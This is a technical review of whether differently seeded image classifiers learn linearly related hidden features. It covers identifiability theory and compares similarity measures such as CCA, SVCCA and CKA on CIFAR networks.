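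The test with smaller subsets makes this worst case unlikely. Suppose that the best possible map for D3 on CIFAR-10 explains 70% of the variance. With 2,048 columns, an in-sample fit would give about 90% on 3,000 images and 76% on 10,000, so the result would not be stable. Plain least squares scored on new images would be even less stable, with about 5% after fitting on 3,000 images and 62% after fitting on 10,000. With 512 columns, one per filter, the in-sample figures would be 75% and 72%. The flat curve that Dong and colleagues describe suggests that their regression had few columns or a penalty that limited overfitting. In either case, the published figures are probably too high by a few points at most.

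### Different, or mostly the same?

Dong and colleagues take the results as further confirmation that training for accuracy does not lead to a unique representation, but they also call the explained variance "relatively large".

The two statements are compatible only because they use different standards. Under the all-or-nothing definition of equivalence, pairs with 53.6% and 99.9% explained variance both count as different, so failing the test is not very informative. Explained variance measures degree, and by that measure most of these pairs are closer to equivalence than to independence.

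The only reference point for calling the explained variance "relatively large" is the 51.2% score of the pair trained to differ. The experiments don't include untrained networks, shuffled images or prediction from class labels alone, so it is hard to say how much of an 80% score reflects shared learning beyond the labels.

Dong and colleagues write that the representations of a similar performing pair "cannot in theory be related by a linear transformation", but this claim goes further than their evidence. Their propositions describe pairs that someone could construct. They concede that a theoretical proof is impossible for two networks with the same architecture and different initialisations. Whether ordinary pairs are linearly related therefore has to be tested empirically, and the measurements suggest a substantial but incomplete linear relation.

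Average explained variance doesn't show whether the choice of seed matters a great deal or hardly at all to a neuroscientist modelling IT, because that depends on which directions of network activity the neurons follow. Suppose network *X* has two uncorrelated directions of activity, with 70% and 30% of its variance, and network *Y* predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all, so explained variance is 70%. Both networks will appear to model a neuron that follows the first direction equally well, but if the neuron follows the second, *X* will appear to model it perfectly and *Y* not at all. Dong and colleagues say they are not against using such networks to model sensory cortex and offer their findings as a reminder of a possible problem.

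### Does depth raise explained variance?

They also conclude that deeper designs generally have higher explained variance. They propose that a deeper network can represent more while the task requires a fixed amount, and that a network with spare capacity "will give a more linear representation".

Six designs cannot establish this, because other properties change along with depth. D1 is the shallowest, but it is also the narrowest at the penultimate layer and the only one without batch normalisation. If it had the lowest score, any of these differences could be the cause. The three CIFAR-100 designs have 8, 8 and 9 layers, yet their scores span 12 points.

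The cleanest comparison is between D2 and D5. Both have blocks of 32, 64, 128 and 256 filters with batch normalisation, but D5 repeats the layers within each block, so it has 15 layers instead of 8. A higher score for D5 would be evidence that depth has an effect, though from only one pair of networks for each architecture. D3 has the same depth as D2 but twice as many filters, so a large gap between their scores would mean that width matters too.

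The argument from capacity also has difficulties, because a deeper network does not necessarily have more capacity. D5 has nearly twice as many layers as D3 but about a third fewer weights. It is also unclear why spare capacity should make two networks more alike, since a network with more ways to solve the task might just as well reach a more unusual solution. The explanation needs a reason why training would favour the same solution each time, and Dong and colleagues do not give one.

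Depth can also refer to a layer's position within a network. Kapoor and colleagues compared corresponding layers of two seeds within ResNet and VGG networks, two standard families of convolutional network, and found that agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined towards the output. This does not contradict Dong and colleagues, who compared only the last hidden layer, across networks of different total depth.

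### Later measurements on the same datasets

Li and Ni (2026) report the closest recent counterpart in *Measured or Real?*. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, from three seeds on each CIFAR dataset. Its penultimate layer has 512 units, each the average of one feature map over its positions. They standardised every unit, fitted a rotation from one seed's units to another's on half the test images, and correlated the rotated units with their targets on the other half.

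| Measure between seeds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of same-numbered units, no alignment | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Mean correlation after the fitted rotation | 0.902 | 0.813 |
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.924 | 0.852 |

The first row is what one would expect if units are numbered arbitrarily. The second row shows strong agreement once the rotation has corrected for this, measured on images not used to fit the rotation.

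These correlations give lower bounds on explained variance. For each unit, the best linear map explains at least a fraction of the variance equal to the squared correlation, because it could apply the same rotation and then rescale the result. The average of the squared correlations is at least the square of their average, so the best linear map between two of these networks must explain, averaged over units, at least 0.902² = 81% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 0.813² = 66% on CIFAR-100. A least-squares fit on 5,000 images would score a few points below the best possible map on new images.

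The first figure falls well inside the range that Dong and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, and the second is at the very top of their range for CIFAR-100. Li and Ni's architecture differs from all six in that study, so this is not a strict replication. But Li and Ni used held-out images, so their results are the best evidence that the earlier figures are roughly right and not a product of overfitting. Because they used the same architecture for both datasets, their results are also stronger evidence of a gap between the datasets than the original ranges are.

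Their result barely depends on the number of images either. Fitting the CIFAR-100 rotation on anything from 25% to 75% of the test set gave correlations between 0.807 and 0.817. The smallest of these fits used 2,500 images, close to the 3,000 at which Dong and colleagues saw their figures settle. (A rotation has fewer free numbers than a general linear map, so it needs fewer images.)

A general linear map would probably not explain much more variance than the 81% and 66% that the rotation explains for ResNet-18. Kapoor and colleagues fitted both kinds of map between differently seeded copies of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Using five-fold cross-validation, they found that linear maps improved only modestly on rotations for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

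Kapoor and colleagues report correlations above 0.5 in the deeper layers. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to only 25% of the variance, which seems lower than Li and Ni's result, but 0.5 is a lower bound across many layers. Part of the gap may also arise because Li and Ni averaged each feature map over its positions, which smooths out small differences in where a feature appears, while Kapoor and colleagues took a single position from each map.

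A network may be unable to use predicted activations even when their squared error is low. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) fitted least-squares maps from the activations of one CIFAR-10 network to those of another with a different initialisation. They then fed the mapped activations into the second network's remaining layers and measured accuracy. Accuracy held up fairly well at almost every layer of a small ten-layer network but collapsed at several layers of ResNet-20. Training the linear map to reproduce the second network's outputs instead recovered nearly all of ResNet-20's accuracy, which shows that a suitable linear map existed at those layers but least squares had not found it.

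## What equal accuracy and equal output probabilities imply about hidden features

Dong and colleagues argue that two networks can give every image the same label and still have penultimate features that no linear map connects. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that an invertible linear map must connect the features if the two networks give every image the same output probabilities, not just the same label, and there are enough classes.

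Both arguments start from the class scores *z = Wh + b*, where *h* is the list of penultimate activations. If two networks give an input the same label, the same class has the largest score in both, but the gaps between scores can differ. Equal probabilities require those gaps to match too. Most of the disagreement comes from this distinction.

### Changing the scores without changing the labels

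Dong and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that applying an increasing function *f* to every class score doesn't change the predicted label. The largest score stays the largest, so softmax still gives it the largest probability.

Take *f(x)* = sign(*x*)|*x*|^1.5, which turns 2 into 2.83 and −2 into −2.83. Here it acts on the scores of three invented photos:

| Photo | Scores (cat, dog, ship) | Altered scores | Top class | Its probability, before and after |
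|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1, 0) | (2.83, 1, 0) | cat | 67%, 82% |
| Dog | (0, 3, −2) | (0, 5.20, −2.83) | dog | 95%, 99% |
| Blurred dog | (1, 2, −1) | (1, 2.83, −1) | dog | 71%, 85% |

The blurred photo's original scores lie exactly halfway between those of the other two. A linear map preserves halfway points, even with a constant added, so it would have to give the blurred photo (1.41, 3.10, −1.41). The altered scores are (1, 2.83, −1), so no linear map turns the original scores into the altered ones.

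Equal accuracy allows even more freedom. Dong and colleagues remark that *f* could differ from image to image and need not be increasing, as long as the top class stays the same.

Proposition 2 extends the argument to the hidden layer. Let network A have features *h* and scores *z = Wh + b*, and let network B have features *h′* and scores *z′ = W′h′ + b′*, with *z′ = f(z)* for every class. Dong and colleagues conclude that no linear map can relate *h* and *h′*. Their proof works backwards from scores to features. It writes

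*h = (WᵀW)⁺Wᵀ(z − b)*

and the same for network B, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The features of each network are then a linear function of its scores. Since the scores of A and B are not linearly related, the features supposedly cannot be either.

Proposition 3 is that network B exists. The features B needs are a function of the image, and by the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. B may need a different architecture from A. A two-layer network is enough for a finite set of images, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it might memorise those images and fail on new ones.

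### The pair trained to differ

In the 2019 version of the work, Dong and colleagues describe how to build such a pair. The first step is to train network A normally and apply *f* to its class scores. The next is to choose a final classifier for network B, such as a copy of A's. The pseudo-inverse then gives the features B would need to produce the altered scores, and B is trained to match them. In their experiment, they trained B on this matching error and the ordinary classification loss together.

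This training produced the D1 pair mentioned earlier. Its explained variance on CIFAR-10 is 51.2%, at least 12 points lower than that of the ordinarily trained D1 pair.

The printed function, *f(x)* = |*x*|√*x*, is undefined for negative *x*, and class scores are often negative. The intended function was probably *x*√|*x*|, which the table above uses. The other obvious correction, |*x*|√|*x*|, would turn −2 into +2.83 and so would not be increasing.

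The repaired function is also very close to a straight line. If *x* follows a standard normal distribution, the share of the variance of *f(x)* that the best line explains is

*R² = (E|x|^2.5)² / E|x|³ = 1.233² / 1.596 ≈ 95%*,

where *E* denotes an average. The result is the same for any other spread around zero. Cubing the scores would bend them much more and leave 60%. A proof that two sets of scores are "not linearly related" is therefore compatible with an explained variance of 95%.

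This makes the 51.2% hard to attribute to *f*. Suppose network B matched its target features exactly and A's scores were independent and normally distributed around zero. A's features would then explain about 95% of the variance in B's, so the curvature of *f* would account for only about 5 of the 49 percentage points left unexplained.

The pseudo-inverse step may matter more. Target features calculated from ten scores vary along at most ten of D1's 64 directions, so the matching error pushes B to discard any other information in A's units. A regression that predicts A from B then fails on the discarded directions, however mild *f* is. B may also have missed its targets, since the classification loss pulls it towards other features. The experiment shows that deliberate training can make two networks' features less linearly related at similar accuracy, but it provides little evidence about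 how much of the gap comes from a non-linear change of the scores.

### Gaps in the argument

The proof of Proposition 2 fails when the hidden layer has more units than there are classes, which is the case that Dong and colleagues assume. For example, if a layer has two units and the only score equals the first unit's activation, the activations (3, 0) and (3, 5) both give a score of 3, and the pseudo-inverse returns (3, 0) for both. It finds the shortest activation vector that fits the scores, which may not be the one the network produced. Dong and colleagues note that the inverse is not unique but maintain that the equation for *h* can hold strictly. It holds only if the activations never vary in directions that the classifier ignores.

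The proposition itself also fails for wide layers. With ten classes and a hidden layer of 20 units, ten units can carry the scores *z* and the other ten can carry *f(z)*. (Adding a constant keeps the activations positive, and the classifier can subtract it.) If network A's classifier uses the first ten units and network B's uses the other ten, the two networks' scores are related by *f*, as the proposition requires, but their hidden features are identical. This construction needs at least twice as many units as classes, which all six designs have.

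The broader conclusion that accuracy doesn't determine the features still holds, for a much simpler reason. If the classifier gives no weight to some direction of hidden activity, activity in that direction can be any function of the image. Two networks could differ completely in that direction and still produce identical labels and probabilities.

An architecture may also permit features that training never produces. Some setting of the weights computes network B's features, but gradient descent from a random start reaches only some of the possible settings, and Propositions 1 to 3 don't restrict which ones.

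Training optimises cross-entropy loss rather than accuracy. This loss, which it minimises, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over images. Suppose that among many images like the cat photo, 67% really are cats, 24% dogs and 9% ships, as the original probabilities imply. The original scores then have an average loss of 0.83 and the altered scores 0.90. Training would therefore favour the original network, even though both networks choose "cat" every time.

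This weakens the claim by Dong and colleagues that the non-uniqueness would arise regardless of the number of training images. Adding ambiguous images like these determines the probabilities more precisely, and *f* changes those probabilities. The objection is weaker for images that have certain labels and that a network already labels correctly. If the dog photo does show a dog, the altered scores reduce its loss from 0.055 to 0.006.

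### Why equal probabilities constrain the features

Roeder and colleagues consider any model whose probabilities come from a softmax over dot products of two vectors, one for the input and one for the answer. In an image classifier, the input's vector is *h*, and the vector for class *i* is *wᵢ*, row *i* of *W*.

Suppose networks A and B give the same probabilities to every class for every image. For any two classes *i* and *j*, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both networks. The sum in the denominator of the softmax cancels from this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves the difference between two scores:

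*(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = (w′ᵢ − w′ⱼ)·h′ + (b′ᵢ − b′ⱼ)*.

Each pair of classes gives one linear equation that connects *h* with *h′*. Choose one class as the reference and stack the equations for the others:

*Dh + d = D′h′ + d′*.

The rows of *D* and *D′* are differences between class weights, and *d* and *d′* collect the constants. If *M* of these equations have linearly independent rows in both networks, where *M* is the number of hidden units, we can keep just those equations and invert *D′*:

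*h′ = D′⁻¹(Dh + d − d′)*.

So B's features are a linear map of A's, plus a constant. The map is invertible because *D* is invertible too. This property is called linear identifiability, and the requirement of *M* independent differences is called the diversity condition.

With ship as the reference class, the three photos' original score differences (cat minus ship, dog minus ship) are (2, 1) for the cat, (2, 5) for the dog and (2, 3) for the blurred dog. Suppose network A has two hidden units whose activations are these two differences. In network B, let cat minus ship equal unit 1 minus unit 2, and let dog minus ship equal unit 2. B gives the same probabilities only if its activations are (3, 1), (7, 5) and (5, 3). For every photo, B's unit 1 is the sum of A's two units, and B's unit 2 equals A's unit 2.

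The derivation doesn't depend on how either network computes its features, so it holds across architectures and seeds. It also resolves the apparent conflict with Dong and colleagues. Applying *f* preserves the differences between all possible scores only if *f* adds the same constant to every score. A non-linear *f* therefore changes at least some of the probabilities, so the theorem no longer applies.

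### More hidden units than classes

With *K* classes there are at most *K* − 1 independent score differences, because every other difference follows from those with the reference class. Roeder and colleagues therefore need at least one more class than hidden units. They regard independence itself as a mild assumption, since randomly drawn weights are almost never exactly dependent. But many image classifiers have too few classes to begin with:

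| Network and dataset | Hidden units | Classes | Directions fixed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 on CIFAR-10 | 64 | 10 | 9 |
| D6 on CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 9 |
| D6 on CIFAR-100 | 512 | 100 | 99 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 512 | 1,000 | 512 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 999 |

In this table, only ResNet-18 on ImageNet has enough classes for equal output probabilities to determine the whole layer. For D1 on CIFAR-10, they would fix nine directions of hidden activity and leave the other 55 unconstrained.

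*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that without the diversity condition, equal probabilities fix only a subspace of the features up to a linear map, which agrees with the count above. The paper studies language models, whose outputs have the same softmax form.

If the output probabilities are equal, a linear map from network A can predict B's nine score differences exactly. A linear map from A can therefore explain at least as much of B's variance as a regression on those nine differences does. Measuring this minimum requires only one network. If D1's variance were spread evenly over all 64 directions, the minimum would be 9/64, or 14%. It is probably much larger in a trained network, because training tends to concentrate activity in the directions that separate the classes.

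CIFAR-100 can fix eleven times as many directions as CIFAR-10, yet explained variance between seeds is lower on CIFAR-100, so the number of fixed directions alone does not predict which dataset shows more agreement. One possible reason is that hidden activity spreads over more directions when there are more classes to separate. Another is that two CIFAR-100 networks are further from having equal output probabilities than two CIFAR-10 networks are.

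Roeder and colleagues report that features came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training. But they tested supervised classification only in a simulation, so these results are indirect evidence about real image classifiers.

### When the probabilities are only close

The proof requires the two networks to give exactly equal probabilities, which real training runs never do. Nearly equal probabilities are not enough, because the linear equations depend on differences between class scores. These are logarithms of probability ratios, so they can change a lot when small probabilities change slightly. Suppose network A gives a photo probabilities of 99% for cat, 0.9% for dog and 0.1% for ship, while network B swaps the last two. No probability differs by more than 0.8 percentage points, but the score difference between dog and ship is +2.2 in A and −2.2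 in B.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, is only 0.018 for this photo despite the swap. It is the average of log(*p*/*q*) weighted by *p*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities from A and B.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while their features are far from linearly related. In the first model of such a pair, all the class weight vectors have the same length, and each image's features lie near the vector of its own class. The second model swaps the positions of some classes, moving the images' features along with their class vectors. In two dimensions, for example, this changes which classes are neighbours, and in general no linear map can undo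 the change.

Lengthening the class vectors without moving the features makes both models more certain of the same labels and shrinks the probabilities of all other classes towards zero. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for features related by an invertible linear map, stayed at about 0.001.

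Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have dissimilar features if each image has only one correct label, as in CIFAR. The same difficulty appears in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, where a unique best solution requires every class to have a positive probability for every image. When each image has a single certain label instead, a network that classifies its training images correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores. Training therefore has no finite end point, and the tiny probabilities of the incorrect classes may depend on when it stops.

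Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the final features reduced to two dimensions. Images of each class formed a cluster, and trucks always lay next to automobiles. But in one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

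This is good evidence that similar loss does not imply similar features. It is weaker evidence that similar output probabilities do not imply them, because the two runs' probabilities were not very close (their KL divergence was about 1.1). The result also depends heavily on the layer being two-dimensional, because ten clusters in a plane have to lie in some order, and that order can differ between runs.

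Wider layers avoid this problem. In nine or more dimensions, ten cluster centres can be in general position, meaning none is a weighted average of the others, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. A linear map plus a constant can then move the centres to any ten new positions, so it can undo any swap. For 100 classes, this takes at least 99 dimensions. All six designs of Dong and colleagues have enough units for their datasets, so swapped clusters are unlikely to explain the unexplained variance. More likely, the two networks arrange images differently within each class.

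Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between models that does limit how much their features can differ. It compares rescaled log-probabilities and takes the worst case over classes, so rare classes count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity between the features, scored from 0 to 1, is at most 2*Mε* for *M* features. With two features, the bound is informative only for distances below 0.25, and the two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart. The bound also requires the diversity condition, so it does not cover layers with more units than classes. In toy classification tasks, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar features, even where the bound was too loose to be informative.

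### Near-identifiability

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* replaces the all-or-nothing definition with one that allows some error. A model is nearly identifiable up to a class of maps, such as rotations, if for any two best solutions, some map in that class brings one solution's features within a distance *ε* of the other's for almost every input. Statistical identifiability means that separate runs agree. Structural identifiability means that they also recover the factors that generated the data, which requires further assumptions.

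Its main theorem concerns layers before the penultimate one. If the outputs are identifiable, an earlier layer is nearly identifiable up to a rigid motion (a rotation or reflection, plus a shift), with an error of at most

*ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ*.

*Δ* is the largest distance between the features of any two images, and 1 + *L* limits how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. The constant *c* depends on the number of units and is about 18.8 for three units. An error as large as *Δ* would be uninformative, because no two images have features farther apart than that. With three units, the error falls below *Δ* only if *L* is less than about 0.0014, so the later layers would have to preserve small distances to within 0.14%.

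Ordinary convolutional classifiers fall far short of that requirement. The theorem also assumes that the later layers never give two different activity patterns the same output, but max-pooling routinely does. For classifiers, the proof starts from Roeder and colleagues' result for the penultimate layer, so it again needs more classes than penultimate units. The theorem identifies a property that would make separate runs agree, but it doesn't predict how well two CIFAR networks should agree.

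The same work measured agreement directly in pairs of separately trained models. The errors below are average distances between matched features at the penultimate layer, divided by *Δ*:

| Pair | Reordering | Rigid motion and scaling | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |

For ResNet-18, allowing a rotation removes almost half of the error left after the best reordering, and a general linear map then removes 15% of the remaining error. Some of that last improvement is automatic, because rotations are a special case of linear maps and the maps were scored on the same images used to fit them. Those images also came from the networks' training data, so the errors on new images may be larger.

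Explained variance depends on both these errors and how widely the features spread around their mean. An error of 0.175*Δ* corresponds to roughly 81% explained variance if the typical distance from the mean is 0.4*Δ*, and roughly 66% if it is 0.3*Δ*. Both figures agree loosely with the measurements on CIFAR.

Two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, had much smaller linear errors of 0.036 and 0.048. This may be because reconstructing an image requires thousands of correct pixel values and so constrains many more directions than a class label does. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models differ in other ways and one pair combines models of different sizes.

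### Which linear map connects two runs?

Even when the task fixes the features up to an invertible linear map, the scores alone do not determine which map, because the classifier can undo any invertible matrix *V* applied to the features. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how training determines *V*.

The problem can be solved exactly for a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix, *E*, and reconstructs it with another, *W*. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, *EEᵀ − WᵀW* never changes, so an imbalance between the two matrices at the random start persists to the end of training. The features learned from two seeds span the same space and are linearly related, but the distances between images differ, and more data does not remove this difference.

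Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does remove it. In this model, all best solutions on the same data then agree up to a rotation, which preserves distances. Experiments by Shi and colleagues supported this. Without the penalty, none of 48 pairs of runs passed their tests of equal distances, equal nearest neighbours or centred kernel alignment at any finite sample size. With it, pairs passed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. At those sizes, pairs also reliably passed a test of whether their features span the same space, with or without the penalty.

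The effect was smaller in real image classifiers. Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-5m, a much larger synthetic relative of CIFAR-10, and passed the features through nine coordinates before the final classifier, matching the nine directions that ten classes can fix. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and nearest neighbours. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbours, contrary to their preregistered prediction. However, the imbalance made distances between images vary more across runs, especially under momentum, a common variant of gradient descent that keeps part of each previous step.

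This may be why a rotation works almost as well as a general linear map in networks such as ResNet-18, which researchers usually train with weight decay. But the explanation covers only the directions that the task fixes. D1 has 55 further directions on CIFAR-10, and any agreement in those directions has to come from the architecture, the images and the course of training.

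## Which part of the representation two seeds share

Explained variance can be high even when two networks share only a few of their directions of activity. Suppose ten directions carry 90% of the variance in a 64-unit layer and the other 54 carry the rest. If a second network reproduces those ten exactly but shares nothing with the other 54, a linear map from it explains 90% of the variance but recovers only 16% of the directions.

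Trained networks often concentrate their activity like this. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measured the effective dimension of their last hidden layer,

*d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²*,

where *λᵢ* is the variance along the layer's *i*-th principal direction. The first principal direction is the one in which activity varies most across images, the second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If all directions carry the same variance, *d* is the number of directions, and if a single one dominates, *d* is close to 1. The layer had 512 units, but its effective dimension was only 7 to 8.

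### Three ways to weight a direction

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of *X*'s units and a weighted sum of *Y*'s units that correlate as strongly as possible across images. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as the smaller layer has dimensions. The usual summary is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations leaves both averages unchanged.

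CCA gives a direction with a millionth of the variance as much weight as the largest one. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) regarded many of the small directions as noise and proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It keeps only the largest principal directions of each layer, usually enough to cover 99% of the variance, and applies CCA to those, so each direction gets either full weight or none.

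Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, starts from pairs of images. For each network, take the dot product of the centred activations for every pair of images and arrange the results in an *n*×*n* table. CKA measures how well the two tables match, on a scale from 0 to 1, by treating each as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. In its usual linear form it equals

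*CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)*.

All three measures use the same ingredients. Let *uᵢ* be the values of *X*'s *i*-th principal direction across the images, scaled to length one, and let *λᵢ* be its variance. Let *vⱼ* and *μⱼ* be the same for *Y*. The dot product ⟨*uᵢ*, *vⱼ*⟩ is then the correlation between the two directions. With *p* units in the smaller layer, *X*, the formulas are:

- mean squared canonical correlation: *Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p*
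- explained variance of *X* from *Y*: *Σᵢⱼ λᵢ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / Σᵢ λᵢ*
- CKA: *Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)*

CCA weights all directions equally, regression weights the target's directions by their variance, and CKA weights both networks' directions by variance. Kornblith and colleagues also show that explained variance is an average of the squared canonical correlations, each weighted by the variance it accounts for in *X*.

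The three can differ greatly even when each network has only two directions. In the table below, *X* and *Y* each have one direction with variance 9 and one with variance 1.

| What the networks share | CCA (mean square) | Explained variance of *X* | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, large in both | 50% | 90% | 0.99 |
| One direction, large in *X* and small in *Y* | 50% | 90% | 0.11 |
| Both directions, with the variances swapped | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

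In the second row, predicting *Y* from *X* would explain only 10% of the variance in *Y*. In the third row, the networks are linearly equivalent, yet CKA is low because the directions with the most variance in one network have the least in the other. The explained variance of 100% correctly shows that a linear map exists, but the CKA of 0.22 is more informative about whether the two networks represent the same images as similar.

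Kornblith and colleagues prefer CKA partly because the variances are reproducible across seeds. They coloured CIFAR-10 test images by their positions along the first two principal directions of one network, then plotted the same images along the first two principal directions of a network trained from another seed. The colours formed a similar arrangement, so the two networks had similar highest-variance directions. A measure that ignores variance cannot distinguish networks that match only in their high-variance directions from networks that match only in their low-variance ones.

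### Finding the matching layer

In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, CCA did much worse than linear regression and CKA. The ten networks had ten layers each and averaged 89.4% accuracy. The test left out the layer of class scores, so a random guess among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

| Measure | Matching layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
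| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

A score of 1.4% is far below chance, so something must have biased CCA toward the wrong layers. The likely cause is layer width. With every position kept, the first layers of this network have 16,384 outputs per image, while the last hidden layer has 64. On 50,000 training images, 16,384 columns of unrelated numbers would explain about a third of the variance in any pattern, so CCA rates a wide layer as similar to almost any other layer.

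Results for Transformers, a later type of network, support this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers to translate English into German and compared their encoders, in which all layers have the same width. With every measure, they now matched corresponding layers far more often than chance would. Accuracy was 88% to 95% for mean squared canonical correlation, 74% to 96% for linear CKA and 37% to 84% for linear regression, depending on where in the layer they read the activations.

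The test shows that CKA is good at telling layers apart in convolutional networks. A measure that does this poorly isn't necessarily a bad measure of similarity. If one layer's activations are almost a linear function of the next layer's, a regression score that is high for both layers against the same layer in another network is correct.

### About ten shared directions

Kornblith and colleagues then asked which patterns produce the high CKA. They multiplied each principal pattern *uᵢ* of network A, a list with one number per image, by network B's table of dot products. If B contains the same pattern, the result points in the same direction as *uᵢ*, and its length gives the pattern's variance in B. If B lacks the pattern, the result is short or points elsewhere.

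The two networks' tables acted alike on A's largest patterns but differently on the smaller ones. In the penultimate layer, which has 64 units, they agreed on roughly ten patterns, close to the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This fits the theory well, since ten classes can fix at most nine directions. The agreement fades gradually, so the count is not precise. The analysis also covers only CIFAR-10, and a stronger test would repeat it on CIFAR-100 and check whether the number rises towards 100.

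Raghu and colleagues tested whether the shared directions affect accuracy. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and used SVCCA to rank the shared directions of a 512-unit layer. Then they removed all activity outside the first few directions and measured accuracy without retraining. Keeping the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. They had to keep many more than 25 individual units to match that accuracy, whether they chose the units at random or took the most active ones.

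The shared directions were also spread over many units. After reducing the layer to its first 20 shared directions, Raghu and colleagues kept only the 100 units most important to those directions, and accuracy fell. The directions therefore seem to draw on more than five units each on average, so matching individual units between networks would not find them.

### How far to trust CKA

The strong showing of CKA in the layer test made it popular, and critics soon found ways to break it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which they had moved one group of images a long way in a single direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

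*ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) · √d*,

where *ρ* is the share of images in the moved group, *m* is the group's average activation before the move, *E*‖*x*‖² is the average squared length over all images, and *d* is the effective dimension. The activations are centred first. If the group is one typical image out of 10,000 and *d* is 9, the limit is about 0.0003. One extreme image can thus drive the score from 1 to nearly 0, although it has to move very far.

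A smaller shift is enough to lower CKA when a whole class moves. Davari and colleagues shifted one class in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, in a direction that kept the classes separable by the same boundaries. CKA quickly fell towards 0, even though a single linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly from both the original and the shifted representations.

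They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while preserving its outputs. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%, and versions with very high or very low CKA between all layers reached 85.5% and 85.4%. Other versions had CKA maps that looked like a carrot or a Christmas tree. In one manipulated network, the retraining had moved part of one class away from the other images, much as in the theorem.

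Davari and colleagues say that they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA and that these problems may never arise in many applications. They worry most about models with an unknown or inconsistent training history. Comparing two seeds of the same training procedure is about as controlled as a comparison can be, and nobody is optimising the networks to fool CKA. Davari and colleagues' advice to use several measures still seems sensible.

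Explained variance has a similar weakness when mapping from *X* to *Y*. If one image in *Y* lies extremely far from all others, it accounts for most of *Y*'s variance, and a map from *X* will usually fail to predict it. A map from *Y* to *X* can give no weight to the direction of that shift if *Y* has no other activity along it. This is another reason to report explained variance for both maps.

CKA is also insensitive to changes in low-variance directions. Davari and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which removing such directions hardly changed CKA but significantly reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations.

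Separately, ordinary CKA is too high when a layer has many units and the comparison uses few images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows this with random matrices and finds that shuffling the images may barely lower the score. For two unrelated layers with normally distributed activity and the same effective dimension *d*, the expected CKA on *n* images is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 images, that is 80% for 4,096 uncorrelated units of equal variance, but under 1% for an effective dimension of 8. The bias can make comparisons of wide, high-dimensional layers unreliable, but it hardly matters for most penultimate layers.

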